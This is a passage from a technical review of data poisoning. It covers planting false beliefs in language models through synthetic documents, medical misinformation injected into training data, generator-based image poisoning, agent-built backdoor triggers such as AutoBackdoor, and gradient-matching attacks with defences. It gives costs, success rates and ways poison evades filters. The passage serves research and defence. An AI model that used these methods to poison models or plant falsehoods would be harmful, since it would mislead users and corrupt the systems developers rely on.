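The cake claim is in the egregious class, since almost any cookbook contradicts it.

For comparison, the team tried two other ways to change what a model believes. In prompting, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. In mechanistic editing, they located the part of the network that links a subject to a fact and overwrote that link.

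### How the planted claims held up

Models trained on the synthetic documents used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help with a faulty trading program, the model built the effect into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. The false law of gravity changed the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the claims also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Prompting did about as well on these indirect tasks, while mechanistic editing mostly failed.

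Trained models held to the false claim more than prompted models did when someone challenged it. In one test, the model's instructions began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told it to answer from common sense. The trained models kept most of their false answers. For example, the model trained on the Kansas claim repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. When asked to find the error in a text about the vote, the trained model objected to a detail of the resulting abortion ban and did not identify the false result.

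In the debates, trained models usually defended the claim with details from the planted documents, while prompted models often gave it up. But the published Kansas debate was a weak challenge, because the opposing model never stated the actual result. It argued that a law passed by such a narrow margin could not have taken effect so quickly. In another test, the researchers gave the models a web search result with a full account of the truth, and belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But a false search result changed the original model's answers to a similar degree, so the models may not have recognised the truth. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore correct a planted belief or pick up a new false one, depending on what it finds.

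Longer reasoning did not do much to reduce belief in the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, told it to think for as long as a full working day, and set fixed budgets of up to 1,200 tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced belief. In one response, the model noted that 350 °F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F. Models switched between the planted claim and the true one during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself, but that is a short chain of thought by current standards. A model trained to question its own knowledge might do better.

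The trained models did not behave as though they were only pretending to believe the planted claims. For comparison, the team told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true. This model gave the false answer to direct questions, but mostly dropped it when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause harm, it also gave up subtle claims and false past events more readily than the trained models did.

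Belief in the planted claims stayed level or rose with model size in families of open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It was also strong in GPT-4.1, which the team trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI's service did not accept plain documents.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A model might act as though a claim were true while its internal computation still marks the claim as false. Researchers look for such a mark with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, known as activations. If h is that list, the probe calculates

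p(true) = σ( w · h + b )

where w · h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers choose w and b so that the probe separates statements they know to be true from statements they know to be false. They can then apply it to new statements.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, such as whether a named organisation is a company or a plant. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the true answer and one with the planted answer. The planted cake claim passed only if the probe classified 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false. Most planted claims passed, except the most egregious. But claims placed in a prompt also passed, even though models dropped them when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

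In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any probe could tell planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 topics they had not trained it on. They included planted truths so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising synthetic text. For each topic, they trained a probe on the other 59 and used it to classify the one left out. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

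The probe may flag a claim even if the model believes it. The team found that the probe had picked up features related to false statements, but also features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal something sounds. The planted documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does. This also exposed the claims in conversation, since models often named the planted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

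Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output as the model wrote its answer. In versions of Qwen3-8B trained on synthetic documents about one false claim, these words were weak for that claim but still appeared for other false claims, so the training had not simply stopped the model from recognising falsehoods in general.

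Their main aim was to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about many different claims, each with its claim in that field, and tested it on claims it had never seen. The original model acted on such a claim, without naming the prompt as its source, in 9% of answers to simple questions. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Words for falsehood also nearly disappeared from the model's middle layers. It was easier to argue the model out of these beliefs than out of beliefs instilled by ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

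Models usually accept a claim in a prompt only shallowly, but training can teach them to accept such claims more deeply, even on subjects the training did not cover. As a side effect, ordinary synthetic document finetuning weakened the model's ability to tell real people and places from invented ones.

### Why plausible falsehoods take hold

Before planting any claims, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer when it had to choose between the false and the true one. On most of their measures, that probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the 24 claims took hold. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted this less well.

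A false claim about a minor recent event is easier to plant because it conflicts with little that the model has learned. One planted claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league in 2022. Some news articles in the training data contradict it, but little else the model has learned depends on his decision. If an event happened after the training data ends, the data contains no reports of it for a false claim to contradict.

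An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with far more. Under the real inverse-square law, the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows with its distance to the power of 1.5. Under an inverse-cube law, the time for a circular orbit would grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. If both laws give Earth a year of the right length, they give Jupiter these years:

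- inverse square: 5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 Earth years
- inverse cube: 5.2² ≈ 27.0 Earth years

Jupiter's year is about 12 Earth years, as many pages report. The planted documents therefore have to compete with both the correct law and the facts that follow from it.

Models probably reject the false law because their older knowledge survives the training, rather than because they notice such contradictions. When researchers pointed out a fact that conflicted with a planted claim, models usually found a vague way to reconcile the two. The wording of the question probably determines which version a model gives. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Models also rarely chose the egregious claims when they could compare full accounts of both versions.

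The cake claim held up better than expected for its class, perhaps because 450 °F is a normal oven temperature for other foods. The researchers assigned the four classes by rough judgement, and a claim can contradict every cookbook but little else.

### How right answers turn into wrong ones

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studies how a model's beliefs change during continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on new text. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-known facts. They paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" for the object that hockey players hit, and wrote both versions in the style of encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts and other texts.

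They measured belief as the difference between two log probabilities:

ΔLL = log p(right answer | question) − log p(wrong answer | question)

A positive value means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, ΔLL is log 3, or about 1.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, ΔLL is about −1.1.

When 10% of the training examples were false, the models preferred or gave the wrong answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% false examples the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The training data contained only statements about the chosen facts, so 10% false examples means that one in ten statements about those facts was false. It does not correspond to a 10% poisoning rate in a web-scale dataset.

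Wrong answers replaced right ones, and the models mostly did not become more hesitant. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% in most conditions, but they should have become more common if the poison had only confused the models. This is a rough measure of uncertainty because it counts any output that matches neither the right nor the wrong answer, including badly formatted ones. The change was also sudden, as a model's preference stayed stable for long periods and then flipped, in one case after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps.

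Churina and colleagues located this change in the network using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each earlier layer to show which answer scores highest there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the shift was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. After training on only false statements, the wrong answer led at the last layer by an average of 7.3 on a logarithmic scale, which makes it about 1,500 times as likely as the correct answer. With 50% false statements, the average lead was 1.5, which makes the wrong answer about 4.5 times as likely. The layer where the wrong answer took the lead varied from fact to fact. "Okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9, but "tiger" did not overtake "cheetah" until layer 26.

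In a second test, the researchers copied activations from a clean model into the poisoned one, one layer at a time. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best near the end of the network. That pattern is limited evidence about where the poisoning acts in the network, because a correction made near the output passes through few poisoned layers that could undo it.

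The heavy training also damaged the models. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply, although most results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, did not change significantly. Early in training, the models could make up coherent reasons for a wrong answer, such as that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the wrong answer, but their explanations broke down into repetition. Some of the changes in the late layers may reflect this general damage.

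Familiar, concrete facts also shifted more than specialised ones, which differs from the result of Slocum and colleagues. The original training data presumably contains more text supporting the familiar facts, but familiarity may have protected them less than it would in a normal mixture of text, because the wrong answers were always close alternatives and the new training data covered almost nothing else.

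### Medical misinformation at a low dose

False documents that an attacker puts on the open web can only reach a model mixed with other text. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this more realistic mixture in a medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 and described by AIhub. They planted misinformation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the collection's documents. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields, then tried smaller amounts.

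The smallest dose was 0.001% of training tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quoting the study, reports that the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase is the more useful figure, because clean models also make medical errors.

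The poisoned text makes up a larger share of the material on its topic than of the whole collection. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in about 0.075% of documents, and poison amounting to 0.001% of the collection would be more than 1% of the material on one topic. This is only a rough guide because real topics differ in size, but it helps explain how such a small share of the data could matter.

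TechSpot also quotes an estimate that poisoning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training data, so the estimate is based on a constant percentage of poisoned data. If success depends instead on the absolute number of articles, as in the 250-document experiments, the attack could cost even less.

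None of the five standard medical tests in the study revealed the damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) reports the same problem in models fine-tuned on poisoned examples. As the share of poisoned examples grew, these models more often recommended a harmful combination of drugs and less often recommended a COVID-19 vaccine. Yet they answered three common sets of medical questions about as well as models trained on clean data.

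Such tests cover a whole field, while poison may affect only a few claims in it. If five of a test's 1,000 questions concern vaccines and poison makes a model get all five wrong, its score falls by at most 0.5 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because the score of a model that answers about 60% correctly varies by around 1.5 points depending on which questions happen to be included. This cannot fully explain the results of Alber and colleagues, because their models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the poison did not cover. The format of the tests probably matters too, since a model can choose the right option in an exam and still write something dangerous in a longer answer.

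TechSpot reports that further instruction tuning and careful prompting did not remove the effect, whereas instruction tuning removed most of the product preferences in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. The medical team therefore proposed checking the model's output. Their program extracts medical statements from an answer and compares them with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other concepts. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, reports that the program caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation. Judging whether doctors could use it would also require knowing how often it raises false alarms.

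### What decides between conflicting claims

Training data often contains both a truth and its contradiction, and how often each appears influences which one a model repeats. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined medical claims that lack good evidence, such as the claim that chelation therapy (a treatment for metal poisoning) cures cancer. When asked directly about the evidence, general-purpose models rejected such claims in 85% of responses and supported them in 10%. Models appeared more likely to repeat a claim when a larger share of the training documents about it supported it. This is only a correlation, but *Layer of Truth* found a similar pattern by experiment. In that experiment, models trained on equal numbers of true and false statements gave wrong answers in only about 30% of cases, so what they had learned earlier still influenced their answers.

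Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, and found that models usually came to believe the planted claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims needed the most. The lower figure is close to the amount used in the vaccine experiment. However, Slocum and colleagues trained on their documents at the end of training, in a mixture that was half poison, and more poison might be needed if it were scattered through pretraining.

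Models apply a planted claim more widely when the documents stating it are varied. The team kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same text. Models trained on these paraphrases gave the false claim in answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on more varied documents, but used it much less in indirect tasks such as Fermi estimates. Testing with direct questions alone may therefore not distinguish a memorised statement from a belief that affects other reasoning.

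Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims but not for egregious ones. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip parts of their code. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, and repeated those 2,000 to keep the amount of training the same, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

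Planting a false belief also worked better when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Realism mattered much less. The original Llama model rated many of the planted documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers. Even an explicit warning that a document was false did little to protect models against the more plausible claims.

Models may learn to consider who is making a claim, as readers usually do. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a model can learn during training which kinds of document are reliable, and then learn more from those. If so, a false claim from an unknown website should have less effect than the same claim from a respected institution.

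Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents containing their planted claims to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and belief in the claims hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. All the planted documents supported the same claim, so the training set contained no disagreement between reliable and unreliable sources. A test in which respected and obscure sources contradict each other would be more informative about ordinary web text. In the setting Slocum and colleagues tested, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by imitating a trusted institution.

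## Models built to generate poisoned data

Slocum and colleagues were able to use an ordinary language model to write their false documents, but poisoned pictures are harder to make. Solving the two-level problem afresh for every picture takes a great deal of computing time. An attacker can instead train a generator, a second network that learns what harmful changes look like and can then produce each new poisoned picture in a single pass. Zhao and colleagues treat these generative attacks as a separate class, largely because of the computing time saved.

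### Replacing the search with a network

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, measured how slow the direct approach is. They began with a training picture and gave it a wrong label, such as labelling a handwritten 5 as a 6. To decide how to change each pixel, they nudged it, updated the victim model on the result, and measured the model's loss on a group of clean pictures. Each round of improvement took hundreds or thousands of trial updates, because a digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values.

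Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and it needs only one trial update per round. In each round, the autoencoder produces a poisoned picture, the victim model trains on it, and the researchers measure the victim's loss on clean pictures. The gradients of that loss show how to adjust the autoencoder, and the change in loss since the previous round shows whether the last adjustment helped.

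The table gives the results when the team used 1,000 clean pictures to measure the damage.

| Pictures | Method | Time per poisoned picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 346 seconds | 96.8% | 8.8% |
| MNIST | Generator | 3.9 seconds | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 3,448 seconds | 71.2% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generator | 14.4 seconds | 71.2% | 20.7% |

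On CIFAR-10, the generator was 239 times faster than the other method and did almost the same damage. Its speed advantage shrinks when the attacker uses fewer clean pictures to measure the damage. With only 10, the two methods took about the same time on MNIST.

Yang and colleagues' experiments exaggerate the danger of a single poisoned picture, because the attacker knew the victim's exact parameters and the victim updated on that picture by itself. In one MNIST test, a single mislabelled but otherwise unaltered digit cut accuracy to about 70%. A normal training run would also include thousands of clean pictures, so these results can't be used to estimate the poisoning rate an attacker would need. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining of a larger network could weaken the attack.

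The poison was also easy to detect. On MNIST, every poisoned image the team tested produced a higher loss than any normal one, so a simple threshold could separate them. The generator's training did nothing to discourage these high losses.

### Noise that a classifier learns instead of the picture

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built a generator that can poison a whole training set. It takes a clean picture x and returns a faint noise pattern g(x), which the attacker adds to the picture without touching its label. No pixel changes by more than the perturbation budget ε. This is an availability attack, and the generator's task is

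max over g of Σ L(x, y, θ(g))

where θ(g) is the θ that minimises Σ L(x + g(x), y, θ)

The second line describes a classifier trained on the noisy pictures. The first line scores the generator by how badly that classifier performs on clean ones.

The researchers trained the generator and a simulated classifier in separate phases, because updating them in turn left both unstable. The classifier first trains on noisy pictures while the generator stays fixed, and the program records every step. The program then replays the record. At each point, it tries one training step on noisy pictures, tests the resulting classifier on clean pictures, and adjusts the generator to make that result worse. The team repeated this cycle 500 times with a fresh classifier each time, so the generator learned to mislead a classifier at every stage of training.

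They then added noise to every training picture, which is a poisoning rate of 100% of examples.

| Pictures | ε, as a share of a pixel's full range | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.25% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.3% | 28.8% | 10% |
| Two ImageNet categories (a songbird and jellyfish) | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% | 50% |

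The MNIST classifier did far worse than guessing, so it had learned to misread digits consistently. To find out why, Feng and colleagues showed their classifiers the noise patterns without the pictures. The classifiers named the right category for 95% of the MNIST patterns, 93% of the ImageNet ones and 73% of the CIFAR-10 ones. They had learned to identify the label from the noise instead of the picture, and clean pictures don't contain that noise. The noise also damaged kinds of model that the generator had never trained against, including random forests, which are not neural networks.

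The owner of a set of training pictures can alter every one of them, which an attacker on the open web could rarely do. Feng and colleagues suggest that a company could release its data for research in this altered form and prevent anyone from training a useful classifier on it.

Their generator is slow to train. Van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) found in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* that training it for CIFAR-10 took 10 days on a single graphics card. ShortcutGen, the generator they built, took two hours on the same card because its simulated classifier keeps its random starting parameters instead of being trained. The generator learns to add noise that makes this untrained classifier give the right labels. When the team used a well-trained classifier instead, the poison lowered the victim model's accuracy by only 2%.

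A victim model trained on ShortcutGen's pictures finished with 10.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 94.1% without poison. However, it had reached 61% after four passes through the data, so a developer who kept the best version would have lost much less accuracy. The older generator held the same model to a peak of 33%. ShortcutGen also did little harm with pictures unlike those it had trained on. Its basic version, trained on CIFAR-10, reduced accuracy on a set of ImageNet pictures only from 89.6% to 83.6%.

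### Damage against detectability

An attacker who can add only some of the training pictures, and expects a filter to check them, needs poison that resembles genuine data. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues trained a generator to make such poison. In a standard generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator makes pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from genuine ones. Their version, pGAN, adds a classifier that stands in for the victim's model.

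Suppose the attacker wants to poison the digit 5. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture G(z), which enters the training set with the label "5". The discriminator D gives each picture a probability of being genuine, and the classifier C learns to read digits from a mixture of genuine and poisoned pictures. The three networks train on one objective:

min over G, max over D and C of αV + (1 − α)W

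V = E[ log D(x₅) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

W = −( λ E[ L(G(z), 5, C) ] + (1 − λ) E[ L(x, y, C) ] )

Here x₅ is a genuine 5, x is any genuine picture with label y, and λ is the share of poison in the classifier's training mixture.

V is high when the discriminator gives genuine fives a high probability and generated ones a low probability. The discriminator trains to raise V, while the generator trains to lower it by making pictures that pass as genuine.

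W is the negative of the classifier's training loss. The classifier raises W by fitting all its training pictures, including the poisoned ones, while the generator lowers it by making pictures that are hard to classify as fives. This measures damage less directly than the method Feng and colleagues used, because it is based on the loss on the poison rather than later mistakes on clean pictures. It relies on the idea that hard-to-fit examples distort the classifier most.

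The weight α sets the balance. At α = 1, only realism counts, and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN that makes ordinary fives. At α = 0, only damage counts. In practice, the generator is updated to lower this score for each picture:

α log(1 − D) − (1 − α)L

Take two invented pictures, both labelled "5". One is a slightly odd 5 and the other looks much more like a 3.

| Picture | Probability of being genuine, D | Classifier's probability of "5" | Loss, L | Score at α = 0.1 | Score at α = 0.9 |
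|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly odd 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.511 | −0.529 | −0.675 |
| Looks like a 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.996 | −2.701 | −0.346 |

A lower score is better for the generator. At α = 0.1, training favours the picture that looks like a 3, which is more harmful but easier to spot. It favours the odd 5 at α = 0.9, with the switch at about 0.79.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN on small classifiers that distinguished threes from fives. They replaced genuine fives with poison, then filtered out pictures too far from a set of trusted examples. With α = 0.1 and 40% of the examples poisoned, the error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. This effect is modest for such a large amount of poison, since 40% of a balanced two-digit set is four out of five of the pictures labelled "5". Higher values of α did less damage. Pictures of sneakers and ankle boots were even harder to poison,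 although the clean classifier made more mistakes on them.

The filter hardly helped. For every α of 0.1 or more, it removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine pictures, because the generator did not produce the unusual shapes that real handwriting sometimes has. An attacker facing this filter would therefore gain nothing from raising α above 0.1. A different filter, such as the loss threshold that Yang and colleagues proposed, could make a higher α useful, because it measures the same quantity that pGAN's generator is trained to increase.

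The trade-off was sharper in a simpler experiment with two overlapping clouds of points on a plane. At α = 0, the poison shifted the classifier's boundary a long way but lay far from the genuine points with the same label. Once realism had any weight, the poison moved closer to the genuine points and had very little effect.

A small amount of poisoned data had a much larger effect when it was designed to cause one kind of mistake. The team trained a classifier for all ten digits on 10,000 pictures and poisoned up to 4% of them. At 4%, or about 400 pictures, the share of threes that the classifier mistook for fives rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while its overall error rate rose only slightly.

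The generator had to train with much more poison than the attack would use. When the share of poison (λ) was small, the poison barely affected the stand-in classifier, so the generator learned mainly from the discriminator and produced pictures that were realistic but fairly harmless.

### Language models that write poison

An image generator can change pixels by tiny amounts, following the victim model's gradients towards more damage. Words can't be changed so gradually. But a language model can already write fluent text on almost any subject, so an attacker can instruct an existing model instead of training a new one.

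*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates poisoned data with an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps. The agent chooses an ordinary phrase as a trigger and writes fine-tuning examples that link it to the attacker's chosen answer. It then reviews the examples, revises or discards the weak ones, and starts the fine-tuning. The researchers present the system as a red-team tool for testing defences. Producing 100 poisoned examples and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents.

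In the first task, the phrase "fast food" should make the model recommend McDonald's. In the second, a trigger in a question about AI companies should make it call McDonald's a famous AI company. The team mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones, so about 1% to 17% of the examples were poisoned. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Recommendation, 10 poisoned examples | Recommendation, 200 | False claim, 10 | False claim, 200 |
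|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 96% | 25% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 94% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31% | 95% | 13% | 63% |

The recommendation task probably overstates how well the attack works. McDonald's is a natural answer to a question about fast food, and the test counted any sensible mention of it as a success. The results include no figure for an unpoisoned model for comparison. The false-claim task is a better test, since no unpoisoned model would describe McDonald's as an AI company.

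The attack also worked on commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On the recommendation task, 100 poisoned examples produced a 98% success rate in GPT-4o-mini. In tests on medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias, 200 poisoned examples produced success rates of about 98% or more.

The agent's poison was no more effective than poison with handmade triggers, which often had slightly higher success rates. In Qwen, a simple handmade trigger produced the false claim in 90% of trials, and the agent's trigger did so in 63%. But the agent's poison was harder to detect. GPT-4 flagged only 5% to 8% of the agent's poisoned requests, compared with 40% to 70% of those with subtler handmade triggers and nearly all of those with crude ones.

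Those low detection rates are unsurprising, because a request that mentions fast food is not suspicious on its own. The pattern appears only across many examples, where the same phrase repeatedly leads to the same company. A filter that compares examples might do much better than one that checks each one separately.

Li and colleagues then tried four ways to remove the backdoor from the Llama model after training on 200 poisoned examples.

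| Defence | Recommendation | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Further fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 73% | 69% |
| Pruning, which removes less important parameters | 71% | 79% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes | 76% | 90% |
| CROW, which trains the model to process text more consistently from layer to layer | 90% | 93% |

All four defences left the backdoor working in most trials. But they did little better against handmade triggers, so the evidence is mixed on whether an agent's poison is harder to remove. The agent's poison resisted CROW more than any handmade trigger did, while clean fine-tuning reduced its false claim more than any handmade trigger's. Each success rate comes from only about 50 test requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

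In the third task, the attack is meant to make a model that reviews scientific papers recommend a "strong accept" whenever a paper contains the trigger. The team used 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The attack was much weaker on this task. Even when half of the examples were poisoned, it succeeded in 56% of trials, and only if the model had first learned to review papers from clean data. When 10% were poisoned, it succeeded in 8% of trials. The researchers suspect that a short trigger has less influence in very long documents.

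Fine-tuning on new, clean reviews then reduced the success rate to zero at every poisoning rate. Clean fine-tuning had left the McDonald's backdoors mostly intact, perhaps because those 200 clean examples were general requests that had little to do with fast food or AI companies. The clean reviews, by contrast, covered the task the attacker had poisoned. If that explains the difference, a defender has to know roughly which tasks or topics the attacker poisoned before clean data can undo the attack.

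The agent in *AutoBackdoor* judges its examples by how they read and gets no feedback from a safety filter or from the trained model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a model given many attempts could produce data that passed a safety screen and still harmed a small research model.

### What a defender needs from a generator

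Zhao and colleagues note that generative attacks usually require knowledge of the target model, which an outsider may have to guess. A defender has full access to the model and its training settings, though the defender's job is harder in other ways.

A defender's generator has to produce many kinds of poison because the defender doesn't know which label, trigger or claim a real attacker will choose, while an attacker needs only one kind that works. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator keeps making a few similar outputs that score well. Muñoz-González and colleagues used standard techniques to reduce this, but a pGAN trained on threes and fives still prepares a classifier for only one sort of mistake. A language model can switch to another topic on request, although each run of *AutoBackdoor* plants one trigger with one chosen answer.

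The defender also needs the correct label for every poisoned example, because adversarial training teaches the model to give that label. The noise generator of Feng and colleagues makes this easy, since adding noise to a picture of a jellyfish doesn't change its correct label. pGAN generates new pictures, and some of its "fives" look like threes while some of its "ankle boots" could pass for high-top sneakers, so nobody can be certain of the correct labels.

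If a text generator works from a chosen falsehood, such as the claim about McDonald's, the defender already knows that the claim is false. If the generator invents its own claims, someone has to check them. If the defender marked a true claim as false, the defence itself would teach the model an error.

Speed also matters more to the defender. An attacker can spend 10 days training a generator and use it once. A defender's model changes throughout training, so poison that would have harmed it earlier may no longer have any effect. At 14 seconds per picture, the method of Yang and colleagues would take about half an hour to poison a batch of 128 pictures. Geiping and colleagues make poison inside each batch without a generator, by matching its gradients to those of the attacker's goal.

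Poisoned examples for language models are cheap to generate. At *AutoBackdoor*'s price of about 2 cents per 100 examples, a million would cost around $200. Finding out which examples actually change the model is much slower. One fine-tuning run in *AutoBackdoor* took 5.5 minutes on a single graphics processor, so a generator that learned from 1,000 such runs, one after another, would need almost four days, and the model it was meant to protect would have changed by then.

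## Adversarial training with fresh poison in every batch

Geiping and colleagues can make fresh poison for every batch without a training run for each attempt, because they attack the model in its current state and estimate the poison's damage from the direction of the next training step. They tested only image classifiers, mostly ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

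### The game between attacker and defender

The attacker looks for poison x_p that makes the trained model give a chosen target x_t the wrong label y_t. The defender can also alter the training pictures before the model learns from them. If Δ stands for the defender's changes, the two sides play a game over the same data:

min over x_p, max over Δ in S of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p + Δ))

The attacker tries to lower the loss for the wrong label, while the defender tries to raise it. Both work by changing training pictures, so any practical method of computing poison also helps the defender.

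A defender who could see the attacker's changes would simply subtract them. But the defender doesn't know the poison or the target in advance, so Geiping and colleagues prepare the model for an average over stand-in targets, which they draw at random from the training data:

max over Δ in S of E[ min over x_p of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p + Δ)) ]

E is the average over stand-in targets and wrong labels, and the inner minimum is the surrogate attack. The hope is that a model that has resisted attacks on thousands of random photographs will also resist an attack on one it has never seen, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

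In practice, the defender never calculates Δ. Ordinary training on the correct label lowers that label's loss, which has much the same effect as raising the wrong label's loss. The defence is therefore a loop that attacks the current model and then trains it on the result.

### The attacks inside the loop

The main surrogate attack is gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced as a way to poison networks trained from scratch. In each training step, the gradient of the loss determines how the model's parameters move. If an attacker could put the target into the training set with the wrong label, the target's gradient would move the parameters towards misclassifying it. To keep the labels correct, the attacker instead makes faint changes to other pictures until their combined gradient points in the same direction.

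Let g_t be the gradient from the target with the wrong label, and g_p the summed gradient from the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (|g_t| |g_p|)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and g_t = (0.3, 0.4). An unaltered training picture gives g_p = (0.4, −0.3), so B = 1, and a small training step on it leaves the wrong label's loss almost unchanged. After the attacker alters the picture, g_p = (0.4, 0.3) and B falls to 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, training on the altered picture lowers the wrong label's loss by about 0.1 × 0.24, or 0.024. Over thousands of steps, these small reductions can add up until the model misreads the target, even though it never trains on the target itself.

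Gradient matching also takes an attacker little computing time. *Witches' Brew* estimates that poisoning ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, takes less than four hours on one graphics processor. An older attack called MetaPoison, which simulates several training steps on 24 models at different stages of training, would need more than 500 days.

Feature collision exploits a picture's features, the numbers that the model computes from it and passes to the last layer. The attacker alters a picture of a dog until its features resemble those of the target, perhaps a bird, while the picture still looks like a dog. When the last layer learns to label those features "dog", it labels the bird "dog" as well. Poison Frogs is the original version of this attack. The later *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) uses several poisons and places the target's features near the centre of theirs.

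These collisions last only if the features stay fixed, as they do in the form of transfer learning where a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network. Training a network from scratch keeps changing its features. *Witches' Brew* compared attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, Bullseye Polytope in 3.75% and Poison Frogs in 1.25%.

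### One batch, step by step

Geiping and colleagues set out the defence as a short algorithm with one main setting, s, the probability that a picture goes into the group the defender will poison. With a batch of 128 pictures and s = 0.75, it works as follows:

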